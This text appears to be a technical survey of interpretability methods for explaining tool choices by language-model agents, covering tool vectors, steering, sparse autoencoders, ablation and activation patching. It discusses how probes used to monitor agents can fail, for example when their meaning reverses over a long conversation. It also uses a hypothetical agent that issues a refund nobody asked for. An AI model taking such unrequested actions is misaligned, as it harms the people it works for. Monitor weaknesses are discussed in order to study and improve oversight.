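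Wu and colleagues built vectors with the original tool names, then tested them on a list where every tool had been renamed with a synonym. In Gemma's middle layer, the old vectors produced the new name in 44 of 210 pairs, against 2 for random vectors. In Qwen and Llama, they did so in 13 and 27 pairs. Vectors built from the new list succeeded in 60 to 132. Part of the middle-layer signal therefore concerns what the tool is for, or at least something that survives a change of name, but most of its effect depends on the list the model is given.

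### Warning of a wrong call

If a request lies almost as close to one tool vector as to another, the model may be more likely to choose the wrong tool. Wu and colleagues therefore used a small gap between the two highest cosine similarities as a warning signal. On BFCL, this signal had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 in three models.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong call as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two wrong calls have gaps of 0.01 and 0.04, and three correct calls have gaps of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06. The wrong call has the smaller gap in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct call, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A signal that ranked calls at random would score 0.5.

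Even with a good AUROC, most alarms can be false when errors are rare. Suppose 15 of 500 calls are wrong, and a threshold catches 10 of them but also flags 125 correct calls. More than nine in ten alarms would be false. The measured AUROCs are also imprecise, because each model made only 10 to 19 errors. With 10 errors, each one accounts for a tenth of the score.

A more serious problem is that the signal mostly reflects which tool lists have example requests. When BFCL has no other request for a tool, Wu and colleagues build its vector from the tool's description instead. A small gap may then be due mostly to a poor reference vector rather than to uncertainty in the model.

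An earlier version of this analysis included a fourth model, Qwen 3 4B, with 61 recorded errors. All of them came from responses cut off by the length limit while the model was still reasoning. The scoring program had recorded the first listed tool it found in the unfinished reasoning as the model's choice. With a higher length limit, the model made 3 errors, too few to analyse. Researchers should therefore check that recorded errors are the agent's own before applying a probe to them.

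### Attending to the right tool

Another way to look for the choice is to measure attention, which shows which tool descriptions the model draws on just before it names a tool. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) measured attention from the last prompt token to each tool's definition, averaged over heads and layers. Across 300 BFCL tasks on each of three models, the models selected the wrong tool in 198 cases. In 80% of those cases, the right tool's definition received the most attention, compared with 21% expected by chance.

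This is decent evidence against the idea that the model overlooked the right tool in a long list. Chen goes further and, based on attempted repairs, places the failure at the "readout", the late step that turns internal information into an output. Moving the right tool to the top of the list fixed 18% of the failures, and listing it twice fixed 17%. Boosting attention to its definition and steering towards it each fixed 91%.

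The internal repairs, however, boost a tool that the experimenter already knows to be correct, and the same boost applied to a wrong tool makes the model choose that one. A strong enough boost will produce the right answer wherever the original error arose, so the recovery rates are a better measure of the boost's strength than of the fault's location. The overlap between the two internal repairs adds very little evidence. Chen reports that 87% of the failures fixed by either repair were fixed by both, but two unrelated repairs that each fixed a random 91% of failures would overlap by about 83%.

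In this experiment, Chen's program forced each candidate name into the reply, calculated the probability the model assigned to it, and took the most probable name as the model's selection. By this measure the models were right 78% of the time, with 198 failures. When they wrote their own calls on the same tasks, they named the right tool 92.9% of the time, which is about 64 failures in 900 attempts. At least two thirds of the 198 failures therefore did not occur when the models answered normally. The attention boost that worked best under forced scoring cut the share of correct names in free writing from 93% to 20%. A much weaker boost corrected two thirds of the free-writing failures and turned 4% of the successes into failures.

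Later layers can use what a head copies from a tool's definition for or against that tool, so heavy attention to a tool doesn't mean that the model favours it either. Liu and colleagues' checking pathways, for instance, make a call less likely. If the weather assistant attended most to `get_weather` and then called `get_news`, the investigator could reasonably rule out that it had missed the weather tool, but would still have to find out how the model used the information.

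### Directions that change during a conversation

All these readings rely on vectors that researchers built from one set of prompts and applied to another. For an agent, the two sets can differ greatly, since a vector built from single requests may have to work after an hour of tool results.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction keeps its meaning. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they retrained it with opposite-day prompts included, which made it insensitive to those prompts.

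Lampinen and colleagues then gave the model existing conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The probe worked about as well at the end of the conversation as at the beginning on general science questions, but its results reversed on questions about the conversation's subject. The model's own answers to the chakra questions fell from 78% correct to 0%. A science fiction story in the prompt had much less effect, and when the model played both sides of an argument, the probe's results switched back and forth with the role. The researchers take this as a sign that the representation depends on the role the model is playing.

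Checking the probe on general questions would not have exposed the problem, because those stayed stable. This is a difficulty for anyone monitoring an agent, who would naturally validate a probe on standard examples and then rely on it in unusual cases.

Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model more likely to answer "Yes" in an empty context. The same direction made "Yes" less likely after the chakra conversation, but more likely, as intended, after a conversation about machine consciousness. A successful check in one long context therefore doesn't guarantee the same result in another.

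These experiments involved few conversations, some of them deliberately strange, and no tool calls. The smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change. Wu and colleagues ran a test closer to agent use, steering three models at a single tool call within stored customer-service conversations. Steering at the last layer switched 31 to 43% of calls, and the rate was nearly as high from the fourth call onwards. Directions at that layer owe their effect to the fixed directions the model uses to score tokens, which cannot change during a conversation, so this result is less reassuring than it looks. Steering in the middle layers, where it does more than promote a word, switched only 6 to 13% of calls. Wu and colleagues did not establish whether the directions had changed or the long context had outweighed the steering.

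### From a signal to a reason

Investigators can sometimes read information from a model without being able to steer with it, and the reverse also happens. When Wu and colleagues built Gemma 3 4B's tool vectors from ambiguous requests, such as "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?", the readout still identified 26 of 30 tools, but steering switched only 12 of 30 calls. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports the opposite pattern for vectors that make a model perform a task, such as those extracted from worked examples in a prompt. Adding the vectors often produced the right answer even when the logit lens, which scores the vocabulary directly from a middle layer's state, could not find that answer at any intermediate layer. A failed readout is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, particularly if the investigator has tried only one kind of readout.

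A model can also use information that does not by itself determine the outcome. *ASA* (2026), a study of steering for tool-calling agents, notes that a parser recognises a call only in a fixed format, so a small shift can determine whether the call goes through even when the model's representation of the intent stays the same.

If reading and steering both succeed in a middle layer, and the results pass the controls for the request's wording and the name's score, an investigator knows that the model's state there distinguishes `get_weather` from `search` and that later layers respond to the difference. But that state could have arisen in several ways. The model might have matched the question to the tool's description, copied the name from an earlier call, or followed an instruction in the scaffold to check the weather before every trip. In all three cases, h could be close to the vector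 for `get_weather`, and adding the difference between the tool vectors could produce `search`.

Steering is especially poor at separating these cases because it overrides whatever led to the original choice. It shows that the model's internal state controls which tool it picks, but not what produced that state. To tell the three explanations apart, the investigator has to change the description, the earlier call or the instruction one at a time and see which change moves the state away from `get_weather`. The tool vector is useful for measuring this because it can detect a partial shift even when the model still makes the same call.

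## Splitting activations into named features

A tool vector only helps with a question the investigator already has in mind, such as whether the model's state is closer to `get_weather` or to `search`. If the call depended on something nobody had considered, such as a date in the request, comparing tool vectors would not reveal it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used without choosing candidates in advance. It splits each activation into a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers then try to name those features. The result is not a list of the model's own concepts, though it is easily mistaken for one.

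### How the split works

An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are tables of weights, the b's are fixed offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. In the standard version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

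loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The squared difference measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The other term penalises the SAE for using many features or large strengths, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, the SAE could rebuild an activation from hundreds of features, few of which would have a clear meaning. Gao and colleagues prefer a design called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

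The triangle of weather, news and directions from the superposition example can serve as a small dictionary. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use those three vectors, the offsets are zero, and the activation is (2, 0.2). The encoder computes 2 for weather, −0.83 for news and −1.17 for directions, and ReLU sets the two negative values to 0. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as (2, 0). The second entry is off by 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the loss is 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24.

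In a real SAE, training finds the directions, and the loss has no term for meaning. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Each feature starts out as a numbered column. To label it, researchers usually give a language model the passages that activate the feature most strongly and ask for a short description. They then score the description by testing how well it predicts which new passages activate the feature.

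A label can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well under an earlier method, which put more weight on covering the cases where the feature is active than on excluding cases where it is not. Similarly, a feature labelled "needs search" might respond only to questions about current prices.

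A good score also doesn't show that the model learned the concept. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. This copy had learned nothing, but the labels for its SAE features could still score highly. Retraining the SAE gave a better warning sign, because few of those features reappeared.

### Different dictionaries for the same activations

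Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, and the choice affects what the features stand for. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters) that splits into three in a larger SAE. They also compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features on the same layer of GPT-2 small. In the larger SAE, 657 features had no close match in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding unmatched features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information.

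A larger SAE may merge concepts as well as add missing ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every combination, but a blue square then needs two of them. With nine features, one per combination, only one is needed at a time, so the sparsity penalty is lower. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one, and it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and "German".

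The penalty can also leave gaps in a general feature. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "needs a tool" and (0, 1) for "about the weather", and every weather request needs a tool. A weather request then has the activation (1, 1), and other tool requests have (1, 0). Two dictionaries can rebuild both perfectly:

| Dictionary | Features active on a weather request | Sum of strengths | Penalty at λ = 0.1 |
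|---|---|---|---|
| "Needs a tool" (1, 0) and "weather" (0, 1) | Both, at strength 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| "Needs a tool" (1, 0) and a combined direction (0.71, 0.71) | Only the combined one, at strength 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

Training favours the combined direction, which leaves the "needs a tool" feature inactive on weather requests even though they all need a tool.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature detects tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its detections are right with how many cases it finds, is 0.81 out of 1. Yet on "short" it is inactive, and a feature for that word is active instead. The direction of the "short" feature contains a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" feature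 sharply reduced the model's preference for the right first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction before ablating it, the effect was no longer significant. The model was therefore using the first-letter information even though the obvious feature for it was inactive. Likewise, an inactive "needs search" feature is poor evidence that the model lacked information about needing to search.

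An SAE's features depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights, even when the data and dictionary size are fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features had a close counterpart under another seed. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%, and about 35% of the features appeared in only one of the nine SAEs they compared. Some of the unmatched features had high-scoring labels, so any single SAE probably misses features that a researcher would find meaningful.

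Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement when they trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in another 75% of the time. The two studies used different models and matching rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. About 10% of the GPT-2 features almost never reappeared, but these were active less often, and removing them did relatively little damage to the reconstructions or to GPT-2's predictions. As a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs may be splitting that region into different features. These results suggest that the features that matter most on ordinary text tend to reappear, but a feature that hardly matters there could still matter for a rare tool call.

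An SAE can also reconstruct activations well even if more training data would still change its features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on activations from 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were only modestly worse, but just 2% of the features closely matched the reference. With 50 million, the reconstructions were very close, but still only 29% of the features matched.

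### The part that no feature explains

SAEs also leave out part of each activation. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a common measure that compares how much the reconstructions worsen predictions with how much setting the activations to zero does. That comparison is very lenient, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the predictions.

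The missing part, called the reconstruction error, is partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) could predict about half of it from the original activation with a linear formula, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. If the cause of a tool call lies in this error, an investigator could examine every active feature without finding it, and a larger SAE might not help.

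### A monitor for tool calls

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, applied SAEs to tool use in GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, and Gemma 3 27B. They took multi-step agent tasks from an NVIDIA dataset and ran the model on the text preceding a given step. They averaged its activations over the last 32 tokens and used existing SAEs at several layers to convert them into features. A Tool-Need probe then used these features to predict whether the step required a tool. For steps that did, a Tool-Risk probe classified the next action as low, medium or high risk. High-risk actions include sending messages, changing passwords and running commands.

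The Tool-Need probe's labels came from the dataset's correct next action, so it predicts what an agent should do, which may differ from what this model will do. Tatsat and Shater also trained probes directly on the activations, without an SAE. The table compares both kinds of probe with the score from always giving the most common answer. For the SAE probes, that score is calculated from the published counts.

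| Accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Need, SAE features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool-Need, raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Tool-Need, always "tool needed" | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Tool-Risk, SAE features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Tool-Risk, raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Tool-Risk, always "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The Tool-Need probes clearly detect some signal. The Tool-Risk scores are higher but less impressive, because most of the actions were low-risk and always answering "low" would score almost as well. The SAE probes still identified 49 of 69 high-risk steps for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, so they could be useful for flagging such steps.

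The features' names don't explain much. For GPT-OSS, the top Tool-Need features have labels such as "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language". These features may reflect the subject of the request, a problem that also affected Wu and colleagues' tool vectors. Gemma's top Tool-Risk features, which concern passwords and logins, sound more relevant, but a feature that detects talk of passwords would predict the risk level well whatever the model was about to do. This is because Tatsat and Shater assigned risk levels by keyword, and their high-risk group includes tools such as `modifypassword`.

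When GPT-OSS worked through held-out tasks itself, it failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe flagged about 75.5% of these missed calls, close to the 74% of all tool-requiring steps it had recognised in the main test. The probe's output thus seems to depend very little on whether the model goes on to make the call. This makes the probe useful for monitoring missed calls, but a poor guide to why the model made the calls it did.

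Tatsat and Shater also tested features by setting them to zero and rerunning the probe. Removing ten features flipped the GPT-OSS probe's answer on 4 of 10 steps, while removing 200 flipped the Gemma probe's answer on 1 of 10. These edits changed only the probe's input, not the language models' activations, so they could not have changed any tool call. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that the ablations are evidence about the probe, and that finding out whether the features control the model's calls would require intervening while it generates text.

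### Known concepts and unexpected ones

Researchers had already seen SAEs lose to simpler methods. Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE matched an ordinary probe at detecting first letters. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage from adding SAEs. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes detected harmful intent better than SAEs did, and gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

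Later work has mostly changed what researchers use SAEs for. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that SAEs are a lower priority, but also announces a new set of them for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the accompanying technical paper, describes the release as a response to a "surge of recent work" that uses SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviours.

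Tatsat and Shater's results fit this history, since raw activations beat SAE features on every measure in their main test. On BFCL, which they had not used for training, the SAE probe matched the correct Tool-Need answer more often than the raw-activation probe for GPT-OSS (87.6% against 84.7%) but less often for Gemma (77.7% against 81.9%). They keep the SAE because it gives an auditor individual features to inspect, which is a reasonable trade only if the features' labels are informative.

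Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods when the researcher already knows which concept to look for, and consider SAEs better suited to discovering which concepts are present. This is the best argument for using SAEs on an agent. When the agent issues a refund nobody asked for, a probe for "the customer asked for a refund" would correctly show that the customer had not. Among the features active just before the call, an investigator might find one labelled "angry customer", which nobody had thought to probe for. They could then rewrite the complaint in a calm tone and rerun the step many times to see how often the agent still issues the refund.

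If the refunds became much rarer, the rewritten complaint would provide the evidence, so it would not matter if another SAE lacked the feature or labelled it differently. Gong and colleagues studied `write_file` in a similar way, using features to form a hypothesis about suppressed tool calls and then switching the features off to test it. However, the absence of a feature doesn't rule out a cause. Even if no active feature is labelled as anger, the customer's tone may still have mattered, because the information could be part of another feature or of the reconstruction error.

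### Testing a feature called "needs search"

Suppose an SAE for the weather assistant has a feature labelled "needs search" that is active before most calls to `search`. An investigator should first test the label on requests that could show it is wrong. The feature should be active on "Who is the mayor of Lyon?" if the model needs to look that up, and inactive on "How do search engines work?" if the model can answer that without searching. If the results are reversed, the feature probably detects the topic of searching.

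Barez and colleagues list three properties to test by intervention: necessity, sufficiency and specificity. To test necessity, the investigator removes the feature's contribution while the model is running:

new h = h − f × d

Here f is the feature's strength and d is its direction. The subtraction leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Replacing the whole activation with a reconstruction would also delete that error, which could change the call by itself. If removing the feature lowered the probability of a call to `search` from 0.9 to 0.2, while removing other features of similar strength left it near 0.9, that would be good evidence that the feature contributed to the call on this prompt.

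If the probability hardly changes, the label could still be right, because a more specific feature may carry the same information. Chanin and colleagues' work suggests checking this by training an ordinary probe for "needs search", finding other active features that share part of the probe's direction, and ablating those features with and without the shared part.

To test sufficiency, the investigator adds the feature at its usual strength to requests that the model would otherwise answer directly. If the model starts calling `search`, the feature can produce the behaviour. If the model also starts calling `get_weather` and `calculate`, the feature is not specific to `search`, and "needs a tool" would be a better label.

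The feature might also just promote the word "search", as steering at the last layer did in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Renaming the tool, as they did, would help to check this. A feature that represents a need for information should still work if the tool is called `lookup`, and if no search tool is available, it might lead the model to say that it needs current information.

The investigator should then repeat the tests with an SAE trained from another seed. The second SAE might split the same direction among several features, none of which looks like "needs search". The direction would still be a cause of the search on that prompt, because the original intervention changed the call, but its name would depend on which SAE the investigator used.

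## Testing whether a component caused the choice

One kind of causal test is to remove a feature and check whether the model still calls `search`. Investigators can run the same test on an attention head, an MLP layer or a group of neurons. They have to decide which component to change, what value to substitute, how to measure the result and what control to compare it with, and each of these decisions can reverse the conclusion.

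### Two routes to the same call

Take again the user who asks the weather assistant about Paris and then about Rome, so that the model can copy `get_weather` from either the tool list or its earlier call. Give each route a strength of 1 when it works normally, and let the stronger one determine how far `get_weather` leads `get_news`:

lead = 4 × (strength of the stronger route) − 1

| Route changed | New strength | Lead | Tool called |
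|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 3 | `get_weather` |
| Tool list | 0 | 3 | `get_weather` |
| Earlier call | 0 | 3 | `get_weather` |
| Both | 0 | −1 | `get_news` |
| Both | 0.5, the average over many requests | 1 | `get_weather` |
| Both | 1, the value on a question about Madrid | 3 | `get_weather` |

Removing one route at a time makes both look unimportant, although the model needs at least one of them. If both routes start at zero, restoring either one brings the lead back to 3, which makes each look important. Either route is sufficient for the call, so neither is necessary.

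The last three rows change the same two routes but give different results. Setting the routes to zero stops the call. Setting them to their average value removes two thirds of the lead but leaves the call in place, so the conclusion depends on whether the investigator measures the lead or the call. Setting them to their value from the Madrid question changes nothing, because both routes supply `get_weather` for that question too.

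The investigator also needs a control, because almost any large change will disturb a model. If zeroing two unrelated heads also produced `get_news`, the fourth row would be no evidence about these two routes in particular.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Removing all three had surprisingly little effect because other heads, which the researchers called backup name movers, compensated for the loss.

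*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. Removing the three name movers reduced the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together reduced the lead by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the lead by 0.57 more than removing the name movers alone, so the backups' response was offsetting part of the loss.

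The effect also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the leading token's score, with its total effect, which is how much that score changes once later layers have responded to the ablation. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of information.

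A later attention layer often compensated by contributing more than usual, and late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found them in a model trained without it.

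*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired the other 0.3. The measured repair was rarely complete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the right token scored higher without the head.

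Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to a rescaling step. A transformer divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size before scoring the vocabulary. Removing a head usually shrinks the vector, and therefore the divisor, so the remaining components contribute slightly more to the scores. If the right token scores 15 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, the score rises by about 0.3. That could offset the loss of a head that had contributed 0.3, even if no other component had changed its output.

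A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component was unimportant. Gong, Lu and colleagues suggest looking for backups by removing the known components, then measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grows. On GPT-2's name task, this method identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. In a broader check, they removed four different kinds of head and measured the repair on new prompts. The ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven of twelve tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. An investigator could still use the method on the weather assistant by ablating the heads that read the tool list and then retesting all the others.

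### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" components are active all along, not only after another component fails. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then moved those neurons in steps from their normal value towards their value on the opposite version of the statement, and measured what later components contributed.

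Ahmad and colleagues call the size of this change the dose. It is 1 at the neuron's normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. A component that switched on only after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed roughly a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A negative slope means that the component opposes the neuron in ordinary runs, so removing the neuron removes that opposition. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses between them fairly well.

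The evidence covers one task and one output token, but it fits some of the GPT-2 results. In GPT-2, the backups already contributed 0.57 before anything was removed, and their contribution grew steadily as Gong, Lu and colleagues removed more name movers. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a similar gradual response in another small model, Pythia-410M. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce the response in Pythia-410M, so it must depend on some longer path.

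An investigator's explanation of an incident should include a component that was already making the tool call less likely, but not one that became active only after an ablation. The latter played no part in the original call.

Ahmad and colleagues' scale also shows why setting a neuron to zero is a poor way to remove its information. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false version. The halfway point is 4, so on the true statement any value v corresponds to a dose of v − 4. Replacing the neuron's value with the average, 4, gives a dose of 0 and removes the information about truth. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −4, while the value for the false version gives a dose of only −1. The neuron never takes a value of zero in normal use, and the model's response to it may have little to do with the information the neuron carries.

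### Twelve neurons and their 4,096 subsets

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) begins with a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but with 18 selected neurons removed it answered "Simba". With 18 random neurons removed instead, "Scar" still had a probability of 0.91. The experiment is sound, but it doesn't show how many of the 18 neurons were needed or whether removing other neurons could have had the same effect.

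In the first of two studies, Yavuz gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons that mattered when zeroed. Zeroing all twelve reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions, and zeroing the same neurons reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions. These results meet the usual standards for showing that a group of neurons caused a choice.

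Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the lead changed by at most 1%. The activations were nearly the same on every question. They typically had a magnitude of about 2.5 and deviated from their average by only 0.12, so zeroing a neuron changed its activation roughly twenty times as much as switching questions would.

Both results are right. The model needs these neurons to answer well, as the fire in Miller's barn needed oxygen, but they do not explain why it chose Paris rather than Stockholm. An investigator who zeroed a group of neurons and saw the call to `get_weather` disappear could wrongly conclude that those neurons explain why the model chose that tool. Comparing with random neurons would not reveal the mistake, but replacing the neurons' values with those from a request for another tool would.

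Yavuz's second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and replaced their values with the ones they had for the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as flipped if the model then scored "Simba" above "Scar". Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

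| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flipped the answer | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
| Flipped by either of two subsets with no neuron in common | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases where it flipped the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it on their own. Two investigators could therefore name entirely different sets of four neurons as the cause of the answer, each with a successful experiment as support.

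Changing either subset is enough to flip the answer, whereas changing one of the two routes to `get_weather` had no effect. The model need not have two separate mechanisms for this to happen, because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose changing any one of four neurons reduces the lead by 1.5. If the lead is 2.5, changing any two flips the answer, so the four form two separate pairs that each work. If the lead is 4, flipping the answer takes three of the four, so any two groups that work must overlap.

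Yavuz's results follow this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact counts matter less than the direction of the difference. Any report of such a test should evidently include the size of the lead before the intervention.

The neurons in the second study carry something specific to the question, since the group chosen for one question had little effect on the others, reducing the lead by a median of 9 to 18%. But when Yavuz filled the neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question, the lead still fell by 85 to 92%. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

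The models were small, and Yavuz picked most of the candidate neurons for their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Flipping subsets may also exist outside the twelve chosen neurons, so the counts probably understate the number of alternatives.

### Patches that open a new route

Researchers can patch a component by replacing only the part of its output that lies along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use.

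Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

Only the third unit carries the input x to the output. The first unit also contains x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. If we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

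The patch works perfectly, although neither of the units it changed played any part in the original calculation. The difference in the first unit between the two runs determines the size of the change, and the patch puts half of that change into the second unit, which does affect the output. No input can produce the patched state, (3, 2, 1).

Makelov and colleagues seem to have found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of sentences that listed Mary and John in opposite orders, and trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model predict the wrong name. They did this in the layer 8 MLP and again in the residual stream after that layer.

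| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers cannot read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but patching one direction inside it cut that preference by nearly half. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its activation space has no effect on later layers. Training can therefore easily find a direction that combines a part that doesn't affect later layers with a part that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to this problem.

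Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the small network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the number. Removing the unreadable part of that unit's direction reduced the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so a genuine explanation would fail the check.

This counterexample is too small to show whether the check works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues left the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. But the same rescaling also brings the output back to 5 for the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output.

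Their objection to the measurement is stronger. A patch that lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of its lead in score without changing the answer. They regard finding a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that reliably removes half the lead would matter even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

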